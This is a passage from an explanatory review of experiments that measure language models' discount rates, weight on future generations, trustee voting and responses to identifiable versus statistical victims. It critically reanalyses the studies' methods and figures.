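Developers may want to set a model's patience directly if it depends so heavily on the prompt. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers.

One of their methods was *activation patching*. They ran the model on two versions of the investment prompt. It chose $20,000 in six months when there was a deadline of eight months, and $500,000 in ten years when there was no deadline. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, to see which layers changed the choice. In this example, copying at layer 20 had little effect, while copying at layer 24 switched the choice completely.

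Three other methods also pointed to layers 17 to 35, but these make up the whole upper half of the network, so the location is not very precise. The researchers could also tell from these layers, with about 95 percent accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error, so the region is not specific to time.

To steer the model, the researchers took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers that avoided explicit words about time. They averaged the model's activations at layer 26 for each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. They could then add this difference to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt to push it toward long-term answers, or subtract it to push the model toward short-term ones. The method worked best at layers 19 to 22, even though long-term and short-term answers were easiest to tell apart at layer 26.

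At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of the long-term answer over the immediate one by about 3.4, which would turn even odds into roughly 77 to 23. The 3.4 comes from averaging the probabilities of the words in each answer, over 20 prompts, so it does not measure the share of choices that would flip.

The researchers also steered the model's replies to 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a crisis, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the replies from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering moved the average by up to 2.7 points towards the long term and up to 5.7 towards the short term. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. The researchers did not check the ratings against human judgments and report no steering results on the questionnaire or the deadline test. The model may have become more patient, or it may only have used more words associated with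 strategy.

It is also unclear what such a direction represents. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen report that steering models along a direction for risk attitudes also changed their discount rates. Models became more patient when steered towards taking risks and less patient when steered towards caution. People show the opposite correlation, with more cautious people tending to be more patient. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much this matters. The result would make sense if a model treats a delayed payment as one that may never arrive.

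### Telling a model to think ahead

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far instructions change the patience of 12 models. Each of its eight questions offered a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to give the number of the first question in which it would choose the later payment.

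The answer implies a *discount factor*, the fraction of a payment's value that remains after the delay. A model that starts to wait at 19 cents has a factor of at least 19/20, or 0.95, over the three extra weeks. The researchers scored the most patient answer as 0.95 and the least patient as 0.62. They gave the test once with the instruction "you need to be future-oriented" and once with "present-oriented" instead. They called the difference between the two factors the model's *manipulability*, which can be at most 0.33.

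Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely even when the prompt stayed the same.

The two reasoning models also waited more readily in the role of a finance minister and less readily in a disaster. Setting the scenario in Iran, the United States or Europe had no effect on any of the 12 models.

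Manipulability measures how well a model follows an instruction about patience. This is useful to know about an assistant, but it is little guide to how patient the model is without such an instruction. The eight questions are also too coarse to measure that patience. A factor of 0.95 over three weeks is compatible with any discount rate from zero to about 140 percent a year. In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4 had a rate of about 200 percent a year, and even at that rate it would start waiting at the third question, one step from the most patient answer.

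The abstract also mentions a comparison with a sample of human decision-makers, but the paper reports neither the sample's size nor the participants' answers. It therefore does not show whether these models are more or less patient than people.

### Patience in a job search

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) inferred models' patience indirectly, from a job-search task. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit each day and a job offer with a stated daily wage. It can accept the wage permanently, or turn it down and see another offer the next day. The prompt states the average and spread of the offers and a small daily chance of dying.

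A patient worker holds out for a better wage. Write w for the wage, b for the benefit and β for the discount factor per day, so that a β of 0.9 makes tomorrow's dollar worth 90 cents today. The worker should accept when

w / (1 − β) ≥ b + β × (expected value of tomorrow's offer)

The left side is the value of earning w every day from now on, and the right side is the value of one more day on benefits followed by another offer. The researchers varied the wage to find the lowest one a model would accept, then calculated the β that would make that wage the right threshold.

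The open models tested had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their average β was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. These values are very low for a daily discount factor. Even at 0.8, $100 in a month is worth only 12 cents today.

The thresholds probably don't measure impatience. The prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, which leaves no reason to discount next month's wages except the chance of dying, so accepting a mediocre job was a planning mistake whatever the model's preferences. The thresholds look more like rules of thumb than solutions to the formula. They rose with the average wage, but in seven of the eight models the chance of dying made no clear difference. In the eighth, OLMo 2, the threshold rose with the chance of dying, although a worker who is more likely to die should be less choosy.

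The results were also erratic. For the same model and wording, the standard deviation of β was typically 0.2 to 0.3 as the researchers changed the wages, the benefit and the risk. Rewording the task as the sale of a financial asset changed β further. Mistral Small 3.1's average β was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, and OLMo 2's was 0.52 lower.

The same models were much more consistent in a simpler task, the *dictator game*, in which a model divides a sum of money between itself and another player. Most offered close to half regardless of the sum, although Gemma 3 usually kept everything.

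The results differ partly because the job search is harder. A model can settle on an even split without calculating anything, but setting a good wage threshold requires weighing all future offers. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted nearly every job. Extra reasoning training did not help. Phi 4 had a clear threshold in 1,029 trials, and the researchers could find a β that explained the threshold in 700 of them. Phi 4 Reasoning had a clear threshold in 758 trials, and they could find a β for 324.

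The method of analysis also makes it easier for a model to look coherent in the dictator game than in the job-search task. Cook and colleagues note that their fairness formula can explain almost any division of the money, whereas the job-search formula rules out many answers, including any wage below the benefit.

### Have models become more patient?

To make the results easier to compare, the table shows what $100 in the future would be worth today at some of the rates above. GPT-4's figures use the exponential formula that Goli and Singh fitted, and the others use the hyperbolic one.

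| Source of the rate | $100 in 30 days | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human controls, Kirby questionnaire | $72 | $17 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, at 200 percent a year | $91 | $33 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby questionnaire | $93 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, Kirby questionnaire | $95 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, median from the search for switching points | $65 | $13 |

Over a month, the supposedly impatient GPT-4 and the supposedly patient Qwen3-4B are almost equally patient. They differ more over a year, but both look patient compared with the human controls, who are less patient than the benchmark Goli and Singh used. Changing the method of questioning lowered Qwen3-4B's valuation of $100 in a year from $52 to $13, a larger difference than the one between the two models.

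A real change over time is still possible. The choices of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 between $20,000 and $100,000 are hard to reconcile with GPT-4's old discount rate, which would strongly favor the $20,000. But none of these teams gave the same test to both the 2023 and 2026 models. The sums ranged from 20 cents to $500,000, the waits ranged from a day to ten years, and the models varied just as widely. Qwen3-4B, for example, is small enough to run on a laptop, so its answers are a poor guide to how the leading developers' models would choose.

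Some recent models may not have a discount rate to compare. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports models' choices between earlier and later payments, with varying sums and delays. A model should be more likely to wait when the later payment is larger and less likely when the delay is longer, but most of the models, including several reasoning models, did not follow that pattern.

The models may also know the tests; Kirby's questionnaire, for example, has been in print since 1999. Cook and colleagues reworded the job search because many models immediately recognised it as a standard problem in economics. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer, it described the questions as a classic experiment on discount rates, named the economist David Laibson, and wrote that it had picked a switching point typical of people. Models' explanations of their own answers are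 unreliable, but this one shows that the model could connect the questions with the research behind them.

Such knowledge could make a model look impatient if it imitates the people in the published studies, or patient if it answers like an economics textbook and waits for any good return. Qwen3-4B looked patient on the published questions and much less so when the researchers changed the sums, as one would expect if it had learned the published answers. But the coarseness of the questionnaire could also produce this gap, so new questions with the same range of sums and delays would be a better test.

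## Weighing people who live later

The discount rates in the last two sections all come from choices about money, and neither research team asked a model about lives, so the rates are weak evidence of how much weight a model gives to people who live later. Applying them to lives gives absurd results. At GPT-4's 2023 rate of about 200 percent a year, saving one person today would be worth as much as saving about 850 billion people in 25 years, more than have ever lived. At the 0.0016 per day that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for Claude and Gemini, it would be worth as much as saving about 16 people.

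### Discounting money and discounting people

Interest is one reason to discount money, but it gives no reason to discount people.

In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes between discounting a future outcome because it brings less well-being and discounting the well-being itself. An extra $1,000 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so someone who expects later generations to be rich can discount their money and still count their welfare in full. Frederick also distinguishes between a person's own future well-being and that of other people alive later. Someone who neglects their pension harms themselves, whereas someone who buries toxic waste may harm people who had no say in it.

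The same issue arises over the *social discount rate*, which governments use to mark down the future costs and benefits of a policy. Economists often split it into two parts with the Ramsey formula:

social discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With growth of 2 percent and an η of 1, the rate is 2 percent even if ρ is zero, meaning that every generation's welfare counts equally. Asking a model for a social discount rate would therefore not isolate how much weight it gives future people. The choice of rate also strongly affects policy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts two climate economists. Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and favoured rapid, aggressive cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a relatively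 high one and favoured slower, moderate action.

Discounting for uncertainty can also look like indifference to later people. If a rescue plan has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a plan due in 100 years has about a 37 percent chance of working. Someone who counts everyone equally should want it to save about 2.7 times as many people before rating it as highly as a plan that is certain to work today. A direct test has to vary the date while keeping the harm or benefit, its certainty, and how well-off the people are the same.

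### How people answer

The best-known survey falls short of that standard. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) polled about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and the government can afford either a program that saves the 100 now or one that saves the 200 later, but not both. A second question changed the terms to narrow down the point at which each person would switch programs.

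| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Implied exponential rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

No constant discount rate fits these answers. At a constant rate, a life that counts for 1/11 after 50 years would count for 1/121 after 100, but the median respondent put it at 1/44. People also discount money at a rate that falls as the delay grows. The rates for money and lives were similar, with the median respondent discounting money at 20 percent a year over five years. Respondents who always chose to take the money now also discounted lives more steeply.

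This could mean that people discount later lives as they discount later dollars, or that they doubted both promises. Cropper and colleagues asked for reasons. In their Washington poll, among those who always chose to save lives now, 31 percent said technology would provide ways to save people later, and another 15 percent said the future was uncertain. Neither reason implies that later people matter less. The reason given by 32 percent, that one should live day by day, is closer to pure time preference.

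Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the median doesn't show. At the 100-year horizon, 47 percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later, so a shift of three percentage points would have raised the median from 44 to about 70. At each of the four horizons the researchers plotted, about 10 percent chose the later program even when it saved fewer people.

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) asked 401 people differently worded questions and found that the wording could change the results dramatically, partly by affecting whether people thought about uncertainty. Many versions showed no preference for present generations. The 44-to-one ratio is therefore a poor benchmark for a model unless the model is asked the same question.

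In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions. They defined a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period. The minority of respondents whom the researchers had classed as impartial between generations gave an average answer of about 19, while the rest averaged about nine. When the question was about government decisions, the averages were about 14 and eight.

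The standard deviations are much larger than these averages, so a few very high answers probably pull the averages up. The question also began with a statement that protecting future generations is a universal value, which may have encouraged generous answers. In two other studies, people reported how much obligation or concern they felt toward the next 100 generations. Both fell almost to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. In one of these studies, people divided 100 points among the present and future generations, so even equal shares would have been small.

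People can have a generation in mind and still give it very little weight, so these results do not contradict the steep trade-offs in the 1994 survey. Law and colleagues also report that 20 to 25 percent of people in research of this kind show high concern that does not shrink with distance in time. A model that counted all generations equally would differ from the average person but resemble this minority.

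### Voting for a person's long-term interests

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how models vote on someone's behalf. A *delegate* votes as the person would, while a *trustee* votes for whatever would be best for the person. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku on 100 fictional American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

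There were 15 policies, each worded in two opposite ways. Ten were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included carbon emissions, genetically modified food and vaccination.

As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good passing or rejecting the policy would be for that person, and the researchers turned the scores into a vote. They did this in two ways. In the first, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅:

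total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

An α of 1 counts all 30 years equally, and a lower α favours the early years. In the second, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, which the researchers combined with a long-term weight w:

total = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

(The paper writes α in both formulas, although a higher α favours the long term in the first and the short term in the second.)

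One fictional voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted a vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The trustee's vote becomes a yes once w, the weight on the long term, exceeds 0.5.

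To measure bias, Fulay and colleagues first asked each model whether each policy would benefit society, without mentioning a voter. These default answers leaned liberal on contested policies. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched the model's default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
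| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Republican voters account for much of the change. Their votes matched the default in 19 percent of cases under a delegate and 62 percent under a trustee, while the match rate for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 percent. For voters earning under $50,000, the rate rose from 54 to 76 percent.

On the five policies on which experts agreed, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the models' default opinions almost always matched the experts on these policies, so a trustee that voted its own opinion would have moved towards the experts too.

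The percentages also combine two changes, because the long-term trustee both estimates welfare instead of predicting a vote and gives more weight to later years. For Margaret, another fictional Republican, GPT-4o predicted a vote against a universal pension. As trustee, it scored the pension higher than the alternative in both the short term (85 against 50) and the long term (90 against 40). Any weighting of the short-term and long-term scores would have favored the pension, so the time horizon did not cause the change in her vote.

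The smaller models also contradicted themselves when acting as trustees. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food in every case and, when the wording was reversed, to ban it in 97 percent of cases. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 100 and 86 percent. Both models seem to have scored almost any proposal on this subject as beneficial. The immigration result depends less on wording. Averaged over the four models, votes for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, and votes against reducing it rose from about 70 to 88 percent.

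The researchers imposed the weighting in this experiment, so it does not measure any model's own time preference. The experiment also leaves out future people, since every score concerns the welfare of one living voter. Much of the benefit of lower carbon emissions goes to people born later, yet the models scored the policy as good for nearly every voter, so their scores may partly reflect a general opinion of the policy.

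### Charities for the present and for the future

Few studies directly test how models value future people. The closest is a side experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how training on short stories changes a model. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 answered 16 open questions about moral priorities, such as whether future people matter as much as people alive now, and another copy of GPT-4.1 classified the answers. Before any extra training, GPT-4.1 favoured the future-focused side in 25 percent of its answers and Kimi in 23 percent. Many of GPT-4.1's other answers took no side.

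The models also chose between two fictional charities in each of 24 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity with an average probability of 16 percent, and Kimi with 13 percent.

These figures may not reflect a strong preference for people alive today, because the charities differed in more than when they would help people. One pair compared malaria nets, which had an estimated cost per child's life saved, with a network for detecting new pathogens, whose value depended on whether dangerous ones emerged. A donor who counts all generations equally could still choose the nets because the evidence for them is better.

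The researchers then trained the models on 6,000 stories. In half of them, a character argues for protecting future generations, and in the other half, for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, link each of these characters to a university. GPT-4.1's share of future-focused answers rose to 55 percent when the future-focused characters were linked to elite universities, and was 21 percent when the present-focused characters were, though the stories were otherwise identical.

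The control version, which assigned the universities at random, is better evidence of how firm the original preference was. It left GPT-4.1's answers to the open questions almost unchanged, at 27.5 percent, but raised the probability of the future-focused charity from 16 to 69 percent. Kimi's results changed on both measures, to 61 and 63 percent. *Story Imprinting* reports similar shifts after neutral stories on other subjects. Because training data that favoured neither side could reverse the original preference, that preference is weak evidence of a settled view about future people.

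A model's agreement with a general principle would not show how it weighs later lives against present ones. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) tests models by having them sort value statements, including one that people should feel "some moral concern for future generations". A model could agree with that statement and still give up 44 later lives to save one now.

### The missing experiment

A better test would be cheap to run. One item could read:

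> Two waste tanks will each leak once. Tank A will leak this year and kill 100 people. Tank B will leak in 100 years and kill 110 people. All the victims will be 30 years old, equally healthy and equally well off. If they survive, they will live to 80 and have no children. You can make one tank permanently safe today, and the repair is certain to work. Nobody will ever be able to repair the other tank or protect the people near it. Which tank do you repair?

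The researcher would vary the number of deaths at tank B and swap the order of the tanks. They would avoid equal numbers, because they would learn nothing from a forced choice between equally good options.

| Pattern of answers | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Repairs A when B would kill 90, and B when B would kill 110 | Roughly equal weight for people now and in 100 years |
| Repairs A until B would kill about 200 | A later life counts half as much, a rate of about 0.7% a year |
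| Repairs B even when B would kill only 90 | Extra weight for later people |
| Repairs A however many B would kill | The date decides, and no discount rate describes the answers |
| Repairs whichever tank comes first in the prompt | No preference between the two groups |

A second version would move the leaks to 100 and 200 years from now. Some philosophers think that people who already exist have a stronger claim than people who may never be born. This view differs from pure time preference, which gives people less weight because they live later. A model with the first view would favour tank A in the first version but treat the two groups equally in the second, where nobody at risk has been born yet. A model with pure time preference would favour the earlier group in both. Human respondents would need to answer the same items, because the 1994 respondents could assume that technology would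 save the later victims.

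## Donations to one named victim or to many

The experiments in this section hold the date fixed and vary who needs help and how many people do. In an early, informal test of scope insensitivity, a blogger asked GPT-3.5 Turbo what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that made some of its employees lose one working day a week. The suggested spending did not rise in proportion to the share of employees affected, and it was the same for every share above 25 percent. It also barely changed when the problem stopped those employees from working at all. The blogger had asked each question in a separate conversation, but the insensitivity disappeared when all the questions were in one conversation and the model could see its earlier answers.

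That test was quick and covered one model, which is now obsolete. In April 2026, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reported ten experiments with 51,955 answers from 16 models. In each experiment, the model has $5 and decides how much to give to people in need. Most of the designs come from research on the identifiable victim effect.

### The evidence from people

Raiyan's main source is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food. Others had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Without further information, people gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and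 $2.83 after reading about Rokia, a large effect (Cohen's d of about 0.9).

Later research has found a much smaller effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments, allowing for unpublished null results, the correlation fell to 0.002, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). Maier's team also ran a large replication of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. In FORRT's public database of replications, the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* gives a confidence interval with an upper limit of about d = 0.11.

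The evidence for the related finding about groups is no stronger. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “identified victim” effect*, reported that identifying a single victim raised contributions considerably, while identifying each member of a group of eight made almost no difference. Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 2,003 Americans and found that identification made no difference for one child or for eight. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which a picture or story of a child changed people's emotions but did not increase how much they were willing to give.

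A model that favours the named child may therefore be closer to the famous early studies than to people in general.

Even where the effect appears, its cause is hard to establish. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that identifying a victim usually gives donors more information, which may be what they respond to. They avoided this problem in an experiment with the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. Some donors read that the charity had already selected a family for a new house, and others read that it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more when the charity had already selected one.

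Raiyan's letters are like the ones about Rokia, so they do not separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of the information given about the gift. The letter about Rokia says that the gift will change her life for the better. The statistical letter describes millions of hungry people but not what a gift would do for any of them, so a donor who cared only about results could reasonably prefer to give to Rokia.

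### The basic experiment

Raiyan used the two original texts and four variants of each. The model chose a donation from $0 to $5 in whole dollars, rated its feelings about the situation and explained its choice. Depending on the prompt, the donation was what the model would give, what a typical person should give or what it would advise someone else to give.

The models gave an average of $4.06 after reading about a named child and $3.79 after reading the statistics, a pooled d of 0.22. Raiyan calls this about twice the human effect, using the meta-analysis as the benchmark. But an appendix splits the same 3,726 answers into two groups, with a d of 0.24 for 876 of them and 0.10 for the other 2,850. Weighted by group size, these average about 0.13, close to the human d of 0.10. The 27-cent gap is also about a sixth of the $1.66 gap in the original experiment with people.

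The appendix divides the answers by *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at 0.7 its answers can vary between attempts. The table shows nine of the 16 models.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
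| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

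The results at both ends of the range, 1.56 and −0.85, are fragile, so the range may overstate how much the models disagree. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other. GPT-OSS-120B also switched between temperatures, but in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5's figure comes from 35 answers, against 130 for most models. Its gap was 17 cents in the 15 answers at temperature 0 and $2 in the 20 answers at temperature 0.7. At 0.7 it gave $5 for every named child and $3 after every set of statistics, so d cannot be calculated at that temperature because the amounts did not vary within either group.

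Cohen's d also exaggerates small differences when a model's answers vary little. Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.30 reflects a difference of five cents. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B has a d of 0.30 because it gave $5.00 for named children and $4.90 after statistics. Both effects are larger in magnitude than the pooled one, although the pooled gap is 27 cents.

The $5 limit hides other differences. Five of the 16 models gave the full $5 for every named child. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave $5 in every trial, so the experiment cannot show whether they would favour anyone if they could give more. Raiyan recalculated the pooled d without those two models, and it rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

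The trials also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Gifts are in whole dollars and each kind of letter has five versions, so if a model always gives the same answer to a given letter, its average must be a multiple of 20 cents. In the appendix, every average is a multiple of 20 cents for all 13 models with a full set of answers. The published effect sizes are also consistent with models repeating their answers. For example, Llama 3 70B Instruct's d of 1.14 at temperature 0.7 is exactly what results if it gave $5 for all five children, $5 after three of the statistical letters and $3 after the other two, and repeated each answer ten times. The repetitions then add almost nothing, and each model's result depends on how it responded to five stories and five sets of statistics. Changing one or two of those responses could remove many of the gaps.

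Raiyan groups the models by type and suggests that training for reasoning reverses the effect, citing GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 are also reasoning models, and all three favoured the named child overall. The best evidence for the idea comes from two models that DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek V3, which is not specialised for reasoning, gave 71 cents more for a named child, while R1 gave 30 cents less. At temperature 0, however, R1 treated the two kinds of victim equally.

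### What one pair of Llama models can show

Raiyan's most prominent claim is that learning from human ratings strengthens the identifiable victim effect, because raters reward replies that sound compassionate. Two pairs of Llama 3 models could be used to test this, since Meta released a base and an instruction-tuned version at each size.

The results from the smaller pair are unusable because the instruction-tuned 8B model always gave $5 and the base model rarely answered in a form the software could read.

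That leaves the 70B pair, in which the d was 0.47 for the base model and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned one. Raiyan concludes that instruction tuning "systematically amplifies" the response to a personal story. The dollar amounts suggest something else:

| Llama 3 70B | Named child | Statistics | Gap | Implied spread | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | $1.83 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.72 | 1.38 |

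Dividing the gap by d gives the implied spread of a model's answers. The gap was 99 cents in the instruction-tuned model, only 13 cents wider than in the base model. The d tripled mainly because the instruction-tuned model's answers varied much less. If they had varied as much as the base model's, the same gap would have given a d of 0.54.

Post-training clearly made this model more generous, raising its average gift by almost $2 for both kinds of victim. Comparing the model before and after post-training does not show whether its preference for the named child also grew stronger. The instruction-tuned model had reached the $5 limit for named children, so it might have shown a wider gap with a larger budget. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of learning from human ratings, because Meta's post-training included several other steps, as Raiyan acknowledges. It covers only one model,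 from 2024.

### One victim, eight or three million

In the other nine experiments, every prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". These experiments therefore measure how a model imitates a human donor, and it may recommend something different as an assistant.

One of them varied the number of hungry children in Mali. The models' average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, whereas the shoppers in the birds study offered slightly more for the largest number of birds. The models again differed widely. Llama 3 70B's gifts fell steeply as the number of children rose, while the number had no effect on gifts from Granite and Qwen3 235B. Across all the models, the number of victims explained about 6 percent of the variation in gifts.

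Some of the fall may be due to how the victims were described. The single victim was "a child named Amara, aged 6", whereas the larger groups were described only as children. In a separate experiment about a sick child, adding the child's age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents. If Amara's age had the same effect, it would account for about two-fifths of the 91-cent fall.

Raiyan calls the pattern *psychophysical numbing*. Dickert et al. (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, use this term for when people value each life saved less than the one before, and care more about saving a high proportion of the victims than a high number. In a standard test, people judge whether it is better to save 4,500 people out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two such studies with 4,799 people in all. Two of their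 five replications found the expected preference for the higher proportion, and three found the reverse.

Raiyan's experiment tests neither part of that definition. It never states how many children a gift would save, and if each extra life counted for less, gifts would still rise with the number of victims, but more and more slowly. A fall in gifts as victims increase is closer to *compassion fade*, which *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reported in Swedish students. When the students donated real money, they gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 kronor to two.

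Raiyan says a rational donor's gifts should rise in proportion to the number of victims, or should at least rise. Proportional giving would soon exceed the donor's means, as in the birds study. A donor who gave $1 for one child would reach the $5 limit at five children. Västfjäll and colleagues also say that help should grow in proportion to the threat, but they mean the response of a whole society, including governments.

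A single small donor, by contrast, has no obvious reason to give more in a larger famine, because five dollars buys the same amount of food whether ten children are hungry or three million. Small and colleagues add that nobody can say what the correct gift is, so one can criticise only inconsistency. By that standard, models that gave the same amount at every scale did nothing wrong.

The fall in donations is harder to justify. Three dollars would still feed somebody if it went to a famine affecting three million children, even though a donor might think it would make a real difference only to Amara. In a large famine, a charity can also choose to help the children in the worst condition. Other donors might meet all of one child's needs, but a famine of three million would still need the money. If anything, these are reasons to give more when there are more victims.

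The same reasoning applies to the experiment about donations to one child or to eight. The children are in a medical centre and may die without treatment. Raiyan varied how much the prompt revealed about them, from nothing to a full description with names, appearance and favourite activities.

| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full description | $3.60 | $3.59 |

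Raiyan calls the equal gifts in the bottom row "perfect quantity neglect". But eight children need about eight times as much treatment as one, so a few dollars would pay for roughly the same amount of care either way. Equal gifts are reasonable for a donor with $5, though they would be a serious error for someone setting the medical centre's budget, which the experiment did not ask the models to do.

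Identifying the victims raised the models' donations to both a single victim and a group, and raised them more for the group. Neither human study found this pattern. Kogut and Ritov found that identification raised donations only for a single victim, and Majumder's team found that it raised them for neither one victim nor eight.

It is also unclear whether the models were responding to identification. For a single child, Raiyan added one detail at a time. The child's age raised the gift, but the gender, name and home town that followed lowered it again, to $3.27, and the name itself brought no increase. Only the full description brought the gift back up to $3.62. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue". A simpler possibility is that the models responded to signs of vulnerability. A seven-year-old sounds more helpless than a person of unknown age, and the full description adds that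 the child weighs only 28 pounds.

The models also rated their own distress and sympathy, and Raiyan estimates that distress accounts for 27 percent of the effect of identification on donations and sympathy for 6 percent. This is weak evidence that anything like distress caused the donations, because the required format put the donation before the ratings, so a model could have generated ratings to match the amount it had already given.

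### Teaching models about the effect

Small and colleagues also tested whether people would become more consistent if they knew about the identifiable victim effect. Before deciding how much to give, half of the participants read that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000 from the public. Reading this made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. The average gift to her fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average gift from people shown statistics hardly changed, from $1.17 to $1.26.

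The same lesson had the opposite effect in models. Gifts to named children did not change, but gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, widening the gap from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan says this closely replicates the human result. Total giving fell in both cases, but people gave less to the named child, while models gave less to statistical victims. The one exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to named children after the lesson and no less to statistical victims.

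(Raiyan's summary table, which compares ways of reducing the effect, contradicts this. It shows the lesson cutting d from 0.35 to 0.19. The 0.19 is probably the size of the fall in gifts to statistical victims, entered in the wrong place.)

Raiyan calls the result a "bias blind spot", because the models correctly described the effect in 94.5 percent of cases when asked about it. That question was easy, since it came after the donation and named the effect. The result also has a more ordinary explanation. The models had instructions to answer as a person would, and they then read in the lesson that people seldom react strongly to statistics. A model that lowered its gift to statistical victims may have used the lesson to play its part better.

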